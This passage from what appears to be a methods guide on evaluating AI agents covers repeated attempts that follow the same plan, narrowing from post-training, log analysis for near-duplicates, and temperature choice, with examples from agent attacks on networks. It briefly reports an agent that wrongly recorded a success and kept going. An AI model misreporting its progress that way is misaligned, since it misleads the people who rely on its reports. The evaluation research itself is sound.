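Two attempts at a task usually differ in wording almost immediately, as they did in the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues. But an agent can still take the same first actions in attempt after attempt, because many different sentences lead to the same command.

### Different words, same plan

Suppose an agent begins a network test by writing a sentence about what it will do, followed by a command. It chooses among twenty equally likely sentences, and after any of them it scans for web servers 95% of the time. Two attempts begin with the same sentence only 5% of the time, but in about 90% of pairs both attempts run the web scan as their first command.

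The same scan of the same network returns the same list of machines, so the model's next input is almost identical in all of these attempts. Models learn from text in which people usually continue a procedure they have begun, so a web scan in the input makes the model more likely to attack a web server. If the agent goes on to the login page in 90% of these attempts, and then tries common passwords in 95% of those, it follows all three steps in 81% of all attempts. A different first action would have produced different output and changed the odds of every later step.

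How strongly attempts agree at the start varies between models. In the 2026 paper *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, four models attempted each of 100 tasks ten times. Pairs of attempts by Claude still agreed 74% of the time at the second step. This implies that, on an average task, between 74% and 86% of Claude's attempts made the most common choice at that step. Pairs of attempts by Llama agreed 38% of the time at the first step and 13% at the third.

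When attempts take different actions, the first difference tends to come early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found that 60% of first differences in tool calls came within the first two steps. This fits the idea that attempts with the same opening steps tend to keep taking the same actions, although short tasks leave little room for late differences.

### An opening that leads nowhere

A shared opening matters most when it can't lead to success. Suppose that in 95% of attempts, an agent starts with an approach that can't work and never recovers. In the other 5%, it starts differently and succeeds 40% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%.

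At this protocol's true success rate of 2%, the chance that fifty attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or 0.36. The 95% upper limit after fifty failures is 5.8%, which is correct for this protocol because it is above the true rate. But if the testers started ten attempts on the other opening, where each has a 40% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.6^10, or 0.99. They would need about 253 ordinary attempts to have the same chance.

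The fifty failures provide very little evidence about the better opening. When all fifty attempts fail, on average only one or two of them used it, and in about a fifth of such series none did. Even two failures with that opening would only rule out success rates above 78%. Someone who knows that the usual opening is hopeless can tell the agent to avoid it, and the agent will then succeed in 40% of attempts.

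The example depends on the agent never recovering from a bad start. If it switched to the other opening in 10% of the attempts that started badly, its success rate would rise from 2% to 5.8%, and the chance that all fifty attempts fail would drop from 36% to 5%.

In some environments, an agent can't recover from a wrong move. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Pushing the box to the right looks like progress but traps it against a wall. To push the box down, the agent would then have to stand on the cell above it, but that cell is occupied, so the agent circles until the attempt ends. The solution is to push the box down first.

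Software rarely traps an agent completely, but agents can still persist with a bad idea. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found that the failed trajectories of three coding agents were consistently longer than the successful ones. In one case, an agent correctly reproduced a fault in Django, then tried a complicated change to how the software creates certain classes when a much simpler change would have worked. The paper concludes that agents need ways to abandon unproductive lines of reasoning. Its case studies compare different agents on the same fault, so they don't show how often one agent would repeat its mistake.

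### Failed attempts that change the same files

In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent, GLM-5.1 in the OpenHands scaffold, five attempts at each of 300 software issues. The agent worked offline, and the researchers had removed the history of saved versions, so it couldn't look up the published fix. It solved 37 issues in all five attempts, 51 in some and 212 in none.

To compare two attempts, the researchers divided the number of files that both changed by the number that at least one changed. If one attempt changes two files and another changes the same two plus a third, the overlap is 2/3. They also scored how closely the two sequences of actions matched, from 0 to 1.

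| Result of the five attempts | Issues | Overlap of changed files | Similarity of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 37 | 0.918 | 0.605 |
| Some succeeded | 51 | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| All failed | 212 | 0.841 | 0.503 |

For 93 of the 198 unsolved issues with an overlap score, the attempts all changed exactly the same files. The other 14 of the 212 unsolved issues have no score because too few attempts changed any files. On average, a single attempt at an unsolved issue changed 80% of the files that all five attempts changed between them. The agent kept returning to the same places after failing there, as one would expect when it has no information from its other attempts.

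Majgaonkar and colleagues found that even failed trajectories identified the right files in 72% to 81% of cases, so the overlap doesn't mean that the agent was looking in the wrong place. If a fault lies in a single file, any sensible attempt will change that file. The actions were also much less alike than the files, so these attempts were not near-copies. It is hard to say whether a similarity of 0.50 is high without a score for attempts that follow deliberately different plans.

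Li and colleagues also point out that each extra attempt solved fewer new issues. One attempt solved 58.4 issues on average, and the next four added 13.1, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.4. Fully independent attempts would show the same pattern, because the first attempts solve the easy issues and leave the hard ones, though Li and colleagues take it as a sign of growing redundancy.

For issues with both successful and failed attempts, the researchers asked an AI model to find the first important difference between a successful attempt and a similar failed one. It found one in 40 of 43 pairs. The difference was in the agent's diagnosis of the problem in only three pairs, in how it changed the code in 25, and in how it checked the result in 12. In this experiment, attempts with the same diagnosis could still end differently. The exact split is uncertain because a second model gave the same type of label in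 only 26 of the 43 cases that both could classify.

Some shared habits did last through whole attempts. On one issue in the programming language Rust, every failed attempt changed the code and then kept reading files without running any tests. SWE-Trail uses such patterns to pick a point in a new attempt where the agent should try an alternative. In 1,060 attempts at the 212 unsolved issues, this produced only three more successes than the same procedure without knowledge of earlier attempts. Either most of these failures had causes other than a shared mistake, or trying one alternative per attempt was too small a change.

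### Seven attempts with the same six actions

Attempts can be much more alike than this when the task is short. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to rewards more likely. They then tested it in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

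In one task, the agent had to find a spray bottle and put it in a cabinet. Seven of its eight attempts consisted of the same six actions: it searched the countertop, went to the dresser, took a bottle, went to the cabinet, opened it and put the bottle inside. The eighth followed the same plan but found a bottle by the toilet. In a second task, cleaning a ladle, all eight attempts had the same six actions as each other.

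All sixteen attempts succeeded, so the agent had little reason to try anything else. The researchers also chose these tasks as illustrations and sampled at a fairly low temperature of 0.4. Eight identical attempts don't rule out variety either, because an agent that takes another route 31% of the time would still produce such a series by chance about 5% of the time.

Fu and colleagues trained a second version of the model with an extra reward for visiting different locations, and it found other routes. In the spray-bottle task, it succeeded in all eight attempts, using three routes. In three of those attempts it went straight to the toilet, which saved one action.

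The researchers made some locations unavailable in 15 tasks, after confirming that each task still had another solution. The ordinary model's success rate fell from 99% to 78%, while that of the model trained for variety fell from 98% to 85%. Each model came from a single training run, so part of the difference could be luck. The result still suggests that an agent can fail because its usual route is blocked, even when it could complete the task another way.

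### How training narrows a model's range

A language model first learns to predict text by a huge number of authors, who would approach the same task in many ways. Developers then train it further to make it useful, which is called post-training. They may train it to imitate good examples, or use reinforcement learning to reward good results. Both methods can make the model favor fewer approaches.

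Early concern focused on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of this method by Kirk and colleagues when describing the general problem. Training favours a few reliably rewarded behaviours, so the model tries the alternatives less often and has fewer chances to learn from them.

Since 2025, much of the debate has been about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a simple model of its effect, in which a language model chooses among strategies that it uses across many problems, and training makes it more likely to choose those that earn more reward on average.

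Suppose 90% of problems are ordinary and 10% are unusual. The standard method solves ordinary problems 80% of the time and unusual ones never, while an alternative method solves either kind 40% of the time. Before training, the model uses each method in half its attempts. Training rewards the standard method more often, until the model uses it 99% of the time:

| | Success with one attempt | Success within ten attempts | Unusual problems solved within ten |
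|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 99% | 89% |
| After training | 72% | 90% | 4% |

The model has become better on average and much worse at the unusual problems. With enough attempts, the untrained model overtakes it.

Training can also miss a good strategy because the model rarely tries it. Many current methods sample a small group of attempts at a problem and compare their rewards. If every attempt fails, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. A plan that succeeds in 2% of attempts, as in the dead-end example, will be absent from 85% of groups of eight. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses an idealised model to show how training can settle on the wrong approach before the right one appears. It predicts that the losses will fall mainly on problems the original model solves only occasionally. Testers also most need many attempts on these problems.

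### Does reinforcement learning lower coverage?

The current dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which compared trained models with their starting models and found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. The starting models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), only 0% to 1% of the problems in two mathematics benchmarks were solved by the trained model but not by the starting model, with up to 1,024 attempts each.

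Later work has found similar patterns. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, kept falling during training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those shares would fit 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

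Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that agents with tools are different. They trained a model to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs, then gave the starting and trained versions 64 attempts at each question. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. On 100 of these, the starting model did slightly better with a single attempt (36.3% compared with 33.5%), but with 64 attempts the trained model solved 81 and the starting model 77.

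This is weak evidence that training added new abilities. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model didn't, and the starting model solved one that the trained model didn't. If neither model had an advantage, a split at least that uneven would arise about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues describe the five as beyond the starting model at any number of attempts, but 64 failures on a question are still consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%. The starting model had also been through post-training, so the comparison doesn't show what the model could do before that.

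A stronger counterexample comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal specifications for programs. With up to 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of problems and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved, a split far too uneven to be chance. But the gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, so more attempts might have narrowed it further.

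The starting model in *AuXSpec* had already learned from examples, which may have narrowed the range of approaches it tried. Zhai and colleagues found such an effect when they trained a copy of their own starting model to imitate expert trajectories. Over 64 attempts per question at the same temperature, the imitating model produced an average of 14.7 different sequences of searches, compared with 40.1 for their starting model and 45.5 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The imitating model also solved fewer of the hardest questions than their starting model, 73 compared with 77.

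The effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on the task and the starting model. Testers can't assume that a post-trained model has lost abilities, or that the original model could never do the tasks the post-trained one fails.

### One favourite answer and a long tail

Models also repeat themselves on tasks with no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1.0. It measured how similar the responses were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, there were two main groups of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to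 a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format, so their embeddings will be similar even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was still some repetition, but less than the similarity scores had suggested.

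They also repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest were spread over many less common ideas, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, with no second large group. About a sixth of the responses offered several metaphors, which accounts for much of this variety. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

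These were short pieces of writing, not attempts by agents, but the pattern resembles the dead-end example in that one option dominates and the others are unlikely but possible. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The similarity between models also suggests that a different model won't necessarily choose a different opening.

### Tasks that produce different strategies

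Some tasks produce much more variety than others. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found that the wording of the task mattered more than the choice of model. When a task was ambiguous, the details agents passed to their tools were less consistent by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, while the differences between the six models on this measure were small enough to be chance. An agent told only to "get into the network" may therefore vary its approach more than one told which machine to attack.

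In Zhai and colleagues' work on search agents, the starting model produced about 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 14.7 for the imitating model on the same questions. Some of these sequences may only reword the same query, because the researchers counted any change beyond simple formatting as a new sequence. Even so, the gap shows that the amount of variety can differ greatly between models.

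Longer tasks also produce more distinct trajectories. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found a correlation of 0.51 between the average number of steps in a task and the number of different action sequences. But this is little evidence that the attempts began differently. Suppose fifty attempts all start with the same dead end, and at each of the next fifty steps an attempt has a 95% chance of taking the most common action. Only about 8% of the attempts will take the most common action at every step, so nearly all the trajectories can be different even though no attempt could succeed after its first action.

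## How can near-duplicate attempts be recognised in the records?

Testers have to look at what happened in each attempt to tell sixty separate failures from one failure repeated sixty times. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that logs can contain the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results, and details such as timestamps and token counts. Testers can use all of these to compare attempts.

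### What a column of failures leaves out

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that recording only success or failure discards the actions and reasoning behind each outcome. No formula can recover this information from the scores. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. If an agent fails all twenty attempts, p is 0 and consistency is 1, the maximum, whether the agent repeated one plan or tried twenty different ones.

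More detailed scores have the same problem. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, tested agents on 106 tasks in business software, with points for each checkpoint an agent passes. Three models attempted one expense-claim task three times each:

| Model | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
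| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

On another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three runs from the same starting state, a spread wide enough to show that the attempts weren't copies.

Equal scores are much weaker evidence that attempts were alike. Shi and colleagues take Doubao's three scores of 0.10 as a sign of a "deterministic failure mode". But an agent that scores 0.10 in two-thirds of its runs, as Gemini did here, would do so three times in a row about 30% of the time. Doubao may also have taken a different route each time, because 0.10 on this task is 2 of 20 points, which an agent could earn at any of several checkpoints.

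### Identical text, repeated identifiers and first differences

The simplest check is to search for attempts with identical text. If two long outputs match completely at a temperature well above zero, the likely cause is a reused seed or a stored answer. This check gives few false alarms but misses most near-duplicates. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, fewer than 5% of final answers matched exactly, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order.

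Testers can also search for repeated seeds and response identifiers, the labels that many hosted services attach to each answer. If two attempts contain the same identifier, the later one probably received a stored copy. Different identifiers and seeds suggest that the model ran again, but it may still have taken the same actions.

Two attempts may be copies only at the start, for example because a cache supplied the first few answers. Testers can detect this by counting the tokens or actions that the attempts share before they diverge. Counting actions is usually more useful, because it ignores changes of wording. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Llama's attempts first diverged at the second step on 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

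This check ignores everything after the first difference. If one attempt starts by listing the files in a directory and both then run the same forty commands, the attempts differ at the first action but are still near-copies.

### Comparing files, commands and sequences

Testers can compare whole attempts by measuring how much the attempts' files or commands overlap, as Li and colleagues did with changed files. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) applies the same measure to types of action, so the order and repetition of actions don't affect the result.

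The paper also has a measure that does depend on order. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent lists the machines on a network, scans a web server, reads the login page and tries a password. In a second attempt, it does the same and then tries four more passwords. Both attempts use the same four types of action, so their overlap is 1, but their sequence similarity is only 0.5. Overlap is the better guide here because the plan is the same. But overlap ignores order, so it would also be 1 if the second attempt took the same four actions in reverse. The choice of measure matters in practice because *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that agents repeat their mix of actions much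 more closely than their order.

Results also depend on what testers count as an action. If an agent does everything through a single command-line tool, all attempts of the same length have identical lists of tool names. Comparing the full commands avoids this, but then two commands that differ only in a file name count as different.

*Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) allows a check on these measures because some of its trajectories followed the same written plan, called a runbook, and others followed different ones. On a task called Markdown, pairs of trajectories with the same runbook shared 19.1% of their exact commands, compared with 12.1% for pairs with different runbooks. Their action sequences were also more alike (53.6% compared with 42.0%). But on a task using OpenFOAM, a fluid simulation program, action sequences were slightly less alike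 with the same runbook (61.0%) than with different ones (63.1%).

These comparisons cover only twelve trajectories on one task and eight on the other, but they show that attempts can follow the same plan while sharing less than a fifth of their commands. They also show that a sequence similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Testers can get one by telling the agent to follow clearly different plans in a few attempts and measuring the similarity between those attempts.

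### Comparing meaning and grouping by strategy

Embeddings can match attempts that express the same idea in different words, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that clearly different ideas can also have similar embeddings.

Embeddings of computer code have a similar weakness. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, asked six AI models to judge whether pairs of programs used different algorithms, then compared those judgements with an embedding model's results. Given one pair judged different and one judged alike, the embedding model ranked them correctly about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A second measure, based on how data and control flow through each program, scored 66%. Jangra and Muresan therefore used both measures as a first filter and left the final decision to AI judges. Testers with thousands of attempts could use the same two-step method.

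Grouping attempts by strategy comes closer to what testers want to know. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) does this for mathematics. An AI model identifies the main concept in each solution, such as a theorem or a transformation, then groups concepts that rely on the same underlying mechanism. According to the paper, superficial differences between responses can inflate the number of groups.

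The groups also depend on who does the grouping. In *DivAlgo*, the AI judges largely agreed about which pairs were more alike, but disagreed about when a variation became a distinct algorithm. Simple keyword rules do worse. When Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in cybersecurity attempts by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they missed some clear refusals that were worded differently. Kirgis and colleagues recommend having people check a sample of the labels, preferably on attempts that were not used to write the categories.

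### The effective number of distinct approaches

Once each attempt has a strategy label, testers can summarise the variety in a single number. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the shares of attempts that use each strategy, then

effective number of distinct approaches = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Suppose 50 attempts use three strategies, with 35 attempts on the first, 10 on the second and 5 on the third. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.54. The effective number of strategies is 1/0.54, or about 1.85, so the attempts are a little less varied than if the agent had divided them equally between two strategies.

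Finer labels raise the effective number even when the attempts stay the same. If a stricter judge splits the largest group into 20 and 15, the squared shares add up to 0.30 and the effective number rises to 3.3.

Other measures of variety use entropy, which gives more weight to rare strategies. For the original split, an entropy-based effective number is 2.2. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) calculates entropy over complete paths of actions. In a long task, this method could count fifty attempts as fifty different approaches even if they all began with the same dead end.

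Jangra and Muresan use the Vendi score, an entropy-based measure that needs no labels because it is calculated from the similarities between attempts. Fifty solutions from the most varied of 24 models had an average score of 4.84, compared with 14.27 for human solutions, even though there were only about half as many human solutions. Any errors in the similarity measure also affect the score.

As with the repeated wrong answers in Bay and Yearick's data, none of these numbers is a sample size for a confidence limit. For fifty independent failures, using 1.85 instead of 50 in the formula would wrongly raise the limit from 5.8% to 80%. The limit can also come out too low. If a full disk stops twenty attempts with twenty different plans, the effective number of approaches is 20, but the failures provide almost no evidence about any of the plans.

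The split does show how much evidence there is about each strategy. If the attempts are independent, 35 failures put an upper limit of 8.2% on the first strategy's success rate. The limit is 26% for the second strategy and 45% for the third, so even after fifty failures in total, the third strategy could still work almost half the time.

### Tracing attempts to the step where they differ or fail

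Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, traced differences between runs on a much larger scale. They studied an agent that searches documentation to answer questions about software products, and ran it ten times on each of 739 questions with the same settings.

The agent found the right page in all ten runs for 50.9% of questions and in none of them for 30.6%. A record of only hits and misses would therefore show ten identical results for about four-fifths of the questions, and a reader couldn't tell from it whether the searches were alike.

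The answers varied more in wording than in meaning. On average, pairs of answers to the same question scored 0.90 on BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare meaning, and 0.49 on BLEU, which compares wording.

An AI judge then set aside every pair of answers that conveyed the same thing. This left 8,092 of roughly 33,000 pairs, and Gupta and colleagues assigned each one to the first step where the two runs differed:

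| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Searching for documents | 43.9% |
| Writing the final answer | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| Number of steps taken | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The largest cause was the number of searches the agent launched at once in its first round, which accounted for 20.1% of pairs. Most of the variation came from decisions the agent made before it wrote the answer.

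The exact percentages depend on the definitions. Four searches in one run and three in another count as a difference even if the searches are for the same information. When the number of searches is equal, the method compares their wording using a fixed cut-off, and the researchers did not test other cut-offs. They also traced only pairs of runs with different answers. Testers with a series of failures would have to trace pairs with the same outcome too, because those are the possible duplicates.

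Testers can also record where each attempt failed, to see whether the same obstacle stopped them all. But attempts can reach the same obstacle by different routes, and a failure may become visible long after the mistake that caused it. In one *SaaS-Bench* task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a company as a customer in an accounting program. The agent also entered a contact person's name, so the program created an individual customer instead. The agent noted a success, attached two invoices and a payment to the wrong customer, and carried on for more than a hundred steps. A tester who looked only at the final state would find the invoices missing and might conclude that the agent couldn't write invoices.

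Sometimes attempts fail alike because the task or the scoring is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues searched τ-bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks, for those that agents almost never solved and that stronger agents failed more often. AI judges and then people checked the logs and found faults in 25 tasks, including contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions and grading errors. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Removing tasks with low success rates would raise the average anyway, so the documented faults are better evidence of flawed tasks than the size of the increase.

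### A pilot with several conditions

Before running a long series, testers can use a small pilot to find out how much the choice of condition matters. They need several conditions, such as different prompts, to compare, and several attempts under each to separate differences between conditions from chance.

Suppose testers make ten attempts with each of six prompts and get 0, 0, 0, 1, 5 and 6 successes. The overall success rate is 20%, and the variance of the six success rates is 0.076. Some of this variance is due to chance, since results would vary even if each prompt had a fixed true success rate. Based on the variation among attempts with the same prompt, chance contributes only about 0.011. The remaining 0.065 estimates the real differences between prompts. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between attempts that share a prompt, so new prompts would add more information than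 repeats.

Six prompts are too few for a precise estimate. When there is enough data, Kirgis and colleagues recommend mixed-effects or hierarchical models, which can estimate the effects of tasks, models and other factors together.

The calculation doesn't work when every attempt fails, because the results don't vary. The prompts might all have a 1% chance of success, or five might never work while the sixth works one time in ten but failed each time by chance. Ten failures per prompt in a pilot would be consistent with either case.

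### Using partial progress when every attempt fails

Even when every attempt fails, testers can still run the pilot analysis if they score how far each attempt got. Suppose all sixty attempts at a 32-step attack fail, but attempts under three of the prompts complete about 9 steps and those under the other three complete about 20. The prompt affects what the agent does. If all sixty attempts instead stop at step 9, testers know to examine that step in the trajectories.

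However, partial scores are a poor guide to complete success. The models in *SaaS-Bench* earned between 23% and 44% of the available points on average, but even the best completed fewer than 4% of tasks. They also passed early checkpoints more often than late ones, so a prompt could raise the score by improving the early steps without helping the agent complete the step where it fails.

One mistake can also lose an agent points at many checkpoints. In the accounting task, creating the right customer was worth 1 of 33 points, but four later checks worth 9 points depended on it. If some attempts make this mistake and others don't, their scores differ by up to 10 points, although the agent may have followed the same plan in all of them. Conversely, an agent that tries an unusual approach may score zero because the checkpoints follow the route the testers expected.

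## How much variation does changing the sampling settings restore?

If testers find from the records that attempts were copies, they can usually fix this by changing the sampling settings. If the attempts were separate draws that kept following the same plan, a higher temperature may produce other plans, but it also makes mistakes more likely in every attempt.

### Seeds, caches and temperature zero

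Three simple changes prevent copying, each from a different cause:

| Change | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A new, recorded seed for each attempt | Attempts that repeat the same random choices | Stored answers, greedy decoding |
| Response cache off, or a cache key that includes the attempt and the series | Old answers that look like new ones | Repeated seeds, greedy decoding |
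| The developer's recommended temperature instead of zero | Copies from greedy decoding | Repeated seeds, stored answers |

Testers need all three, because any one of these causes can produce copies. Seeds must also differ between series, or a second series may repeat the first.

Raising the temperature above zero can also increase the success rate, as it did for DeepSWE. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, found one reason: with greedy decoding (temperature zero), at least half of the models' attempts at competition mathematics problems ended in a loop of repeated reasoning. Six models solved 30.6% of one set of problems with greedy decoding and 42.4% at temperature 0.6.

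Tool use shows a similar pattern. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration* (2026) had models propose several actions at each step and then combined them. This worked much better than greedy decoding, and correct tool calls appeared more often at higher temperatures. Part of the gain came from combining the proposals, so the experiment doesn't show how much temperature alone would help a single attempt.

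Evaluators still use temperature zero for long agent tasks. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, used it for four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fifth, Kimi K2.6, ran at 1.0 only because its provider restricts changes to the setting. Repeating those runs to look for rare successes might produce many more nearly identical attempts from the four models than from Kimi.

None of these changes affects the prompt or the environment, and an agent that usually opens with a hopeless approach may keep doing so.

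### What a higher temperature gains and costs

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step, so an agent is more likely to choose an unusual plan, but also more likely to mistype a command while carrying it out.

Suppose that at temperature 1 an agent picks the only workable plan in 5% of attempts. It then has to write 100 tokens exactly, with a 0.1% chance of error at each, and any error ruins the attempt. If every choice is between two options, the temperature formula gives these results:

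| Temperature | Picks the workable plan | Writes 100 tokens without error | Success rate | Success rate if the plan needs 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 99.99% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 3.7% | 95% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 1.0 | 5.0% | 90% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 1.25 | 8.7% | 67% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 37% | 4.5% | 0.0006% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 4% | 0.8% | almost 0% |

For the 100-token plan, the best temperature is about 1.25. Raising it from 1 to 1.25 lowers the chance that sixty attempts all fail from 6% to 3%, but raising it to 2 increases that chance to 61%. For the 1,000-token plan, the best temperature is about 0.9, because a longer attempt has more places to go wrong. Real agents can correct many of their errors, so their success rates should fall less steeply as temperature rises.

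If all attempts at a single task use one temperature, the best temperature is the same for one attempt as for many, because the chance that they all fail is lowest where the success rate per attempt is highest.

When testers choose one temperature for many tasks, the best choice can depend on the number of attempts per task. Suppose an agent solves an easy task in 90% of attempts at temperature 0.6 and 60% at 1.2. It solves a hard task in 0.5% of attempts at 0.6 and 5% at 1.2. With one attempt per task, the lower temperature gives the higher average success rate, 45% compared with 33%. With fifty attempts, the agent will almost certainly solve the easy task at either temperature, so nearly all of the difference comes from the hard task. Average coverage, the expected share of tasks solved at least once, is then 61% at the lower temperature and 96% at the higher one.

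A temperature that a developer chose to get good single answers to ordinary requests may therefore be too low for testing whether a model can ever complete a very hard task.

### How success changes with temperature

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how success rates depend on temperature. They tested four models of up to 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically sampled 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

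Orly and colleagues call the curve of success rate against temperature a question's temperature profile. Nearly all profiles had one of two shapes. Some started at 100% at temperature zero and fell as the temperature rose. The others started at 0%, rose to a single peak and then fell, like the 100-token example. The curve-fitting method allowed only one peak, but the researchers report that few questions deviated from this pattern and that most deviations could have been due to chance.

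Harder questions had a narrower range of useful temperatures, which the paper defines as those with at least half the peak success rate. Among mathematics questions whose best temperature was not near zero, the average best temperature rose with difficulty for three models, including GPT-OSS 20B, where it went from 0.74 to 0.90. It fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B.

Testers can also divide their attempts between several temperatures. The attempts are independent, so the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure, which differ between temperatures.

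Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture of temperatures for each number of attempts. This mixture beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of that advantage disappeared when the single temperature could also change with the number of attempts. Spreading attempts evenly over the whole temperature range did a little worse than a well-chosen single temperature, but never much worse.

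Mixing temperatures helps so little because it spends some of the attempts at the wrong temperature. Suppose a task needs either a low or a high temperature and the testers don't know which. They could make thirty attempts at each, or sixty at a temperature in between. If the success rate is 4% at the right temperature and zero at the wrong one, the mixture produces at least one success 71% of the time. Sixty attempts at the middle temperature do so 84% of the time if the success rate there is 3%, and 45% of the time if it is 1%. Mixing is better only if the success rate at the middle temperature is below about 2%, half the rate at the right one.

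Testers can't find a good single temperature from a series of sixty failures, because they need tasks that the model sometimes solves. They could use easier tasks. Orly and colleagues found that choosing the temperature on a set with a very different mix of difficulty usually reduced performance by less than 10%. However, they left out all questions with a peak success rate below 0.1%, including those that no model answer ever solved. A dangerous-capability task with no successes may belong to that group, so using a mixture of temperatures is a reasonable precaution.

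Splitting attempts across temperatures weakens the evidence about each one. If sixty attempts fail, twenty at each of three temperatures, the 4.9% upper limit applies to the average of the three success rates. The upper limit for any single temperature is 14%.

### Variety that no temperature reached

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) compared raising the temperature with retraining the model to give more varied answers. It tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests.

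For the retraining, the researchers had the model write five solutions to each problem, one after another. They showed it its earlier solutions and asked for a different one each time. Then they trained the model to produce each of the five from the problem alone. They didn't check whether any were correct, so the training gave the model no information about the right answers.

They also tested the original model at twelve temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0. To measure variety, they scored how much correct programs differed in structure, ignoring differences such as variable names. A score of 0 means identical structure.

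| Model | Temperature | Coverage with 100 attempts | Structural variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.851 | 0.072 |
| Original | 2.6 | 0.910 | 0.175 |
| Retrained | 0.8 | 0.960 | 0.264 |

The original model's coverage peaked at a temperature of 2.6, with a gain equivalent to about ten more problems, and dropped steeply near 3.0. The retrained model's coverage was 5 points above that peak, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The difference in variety is clearer, because the original model didn't reach the retrained model's 0.264 at any temperature.

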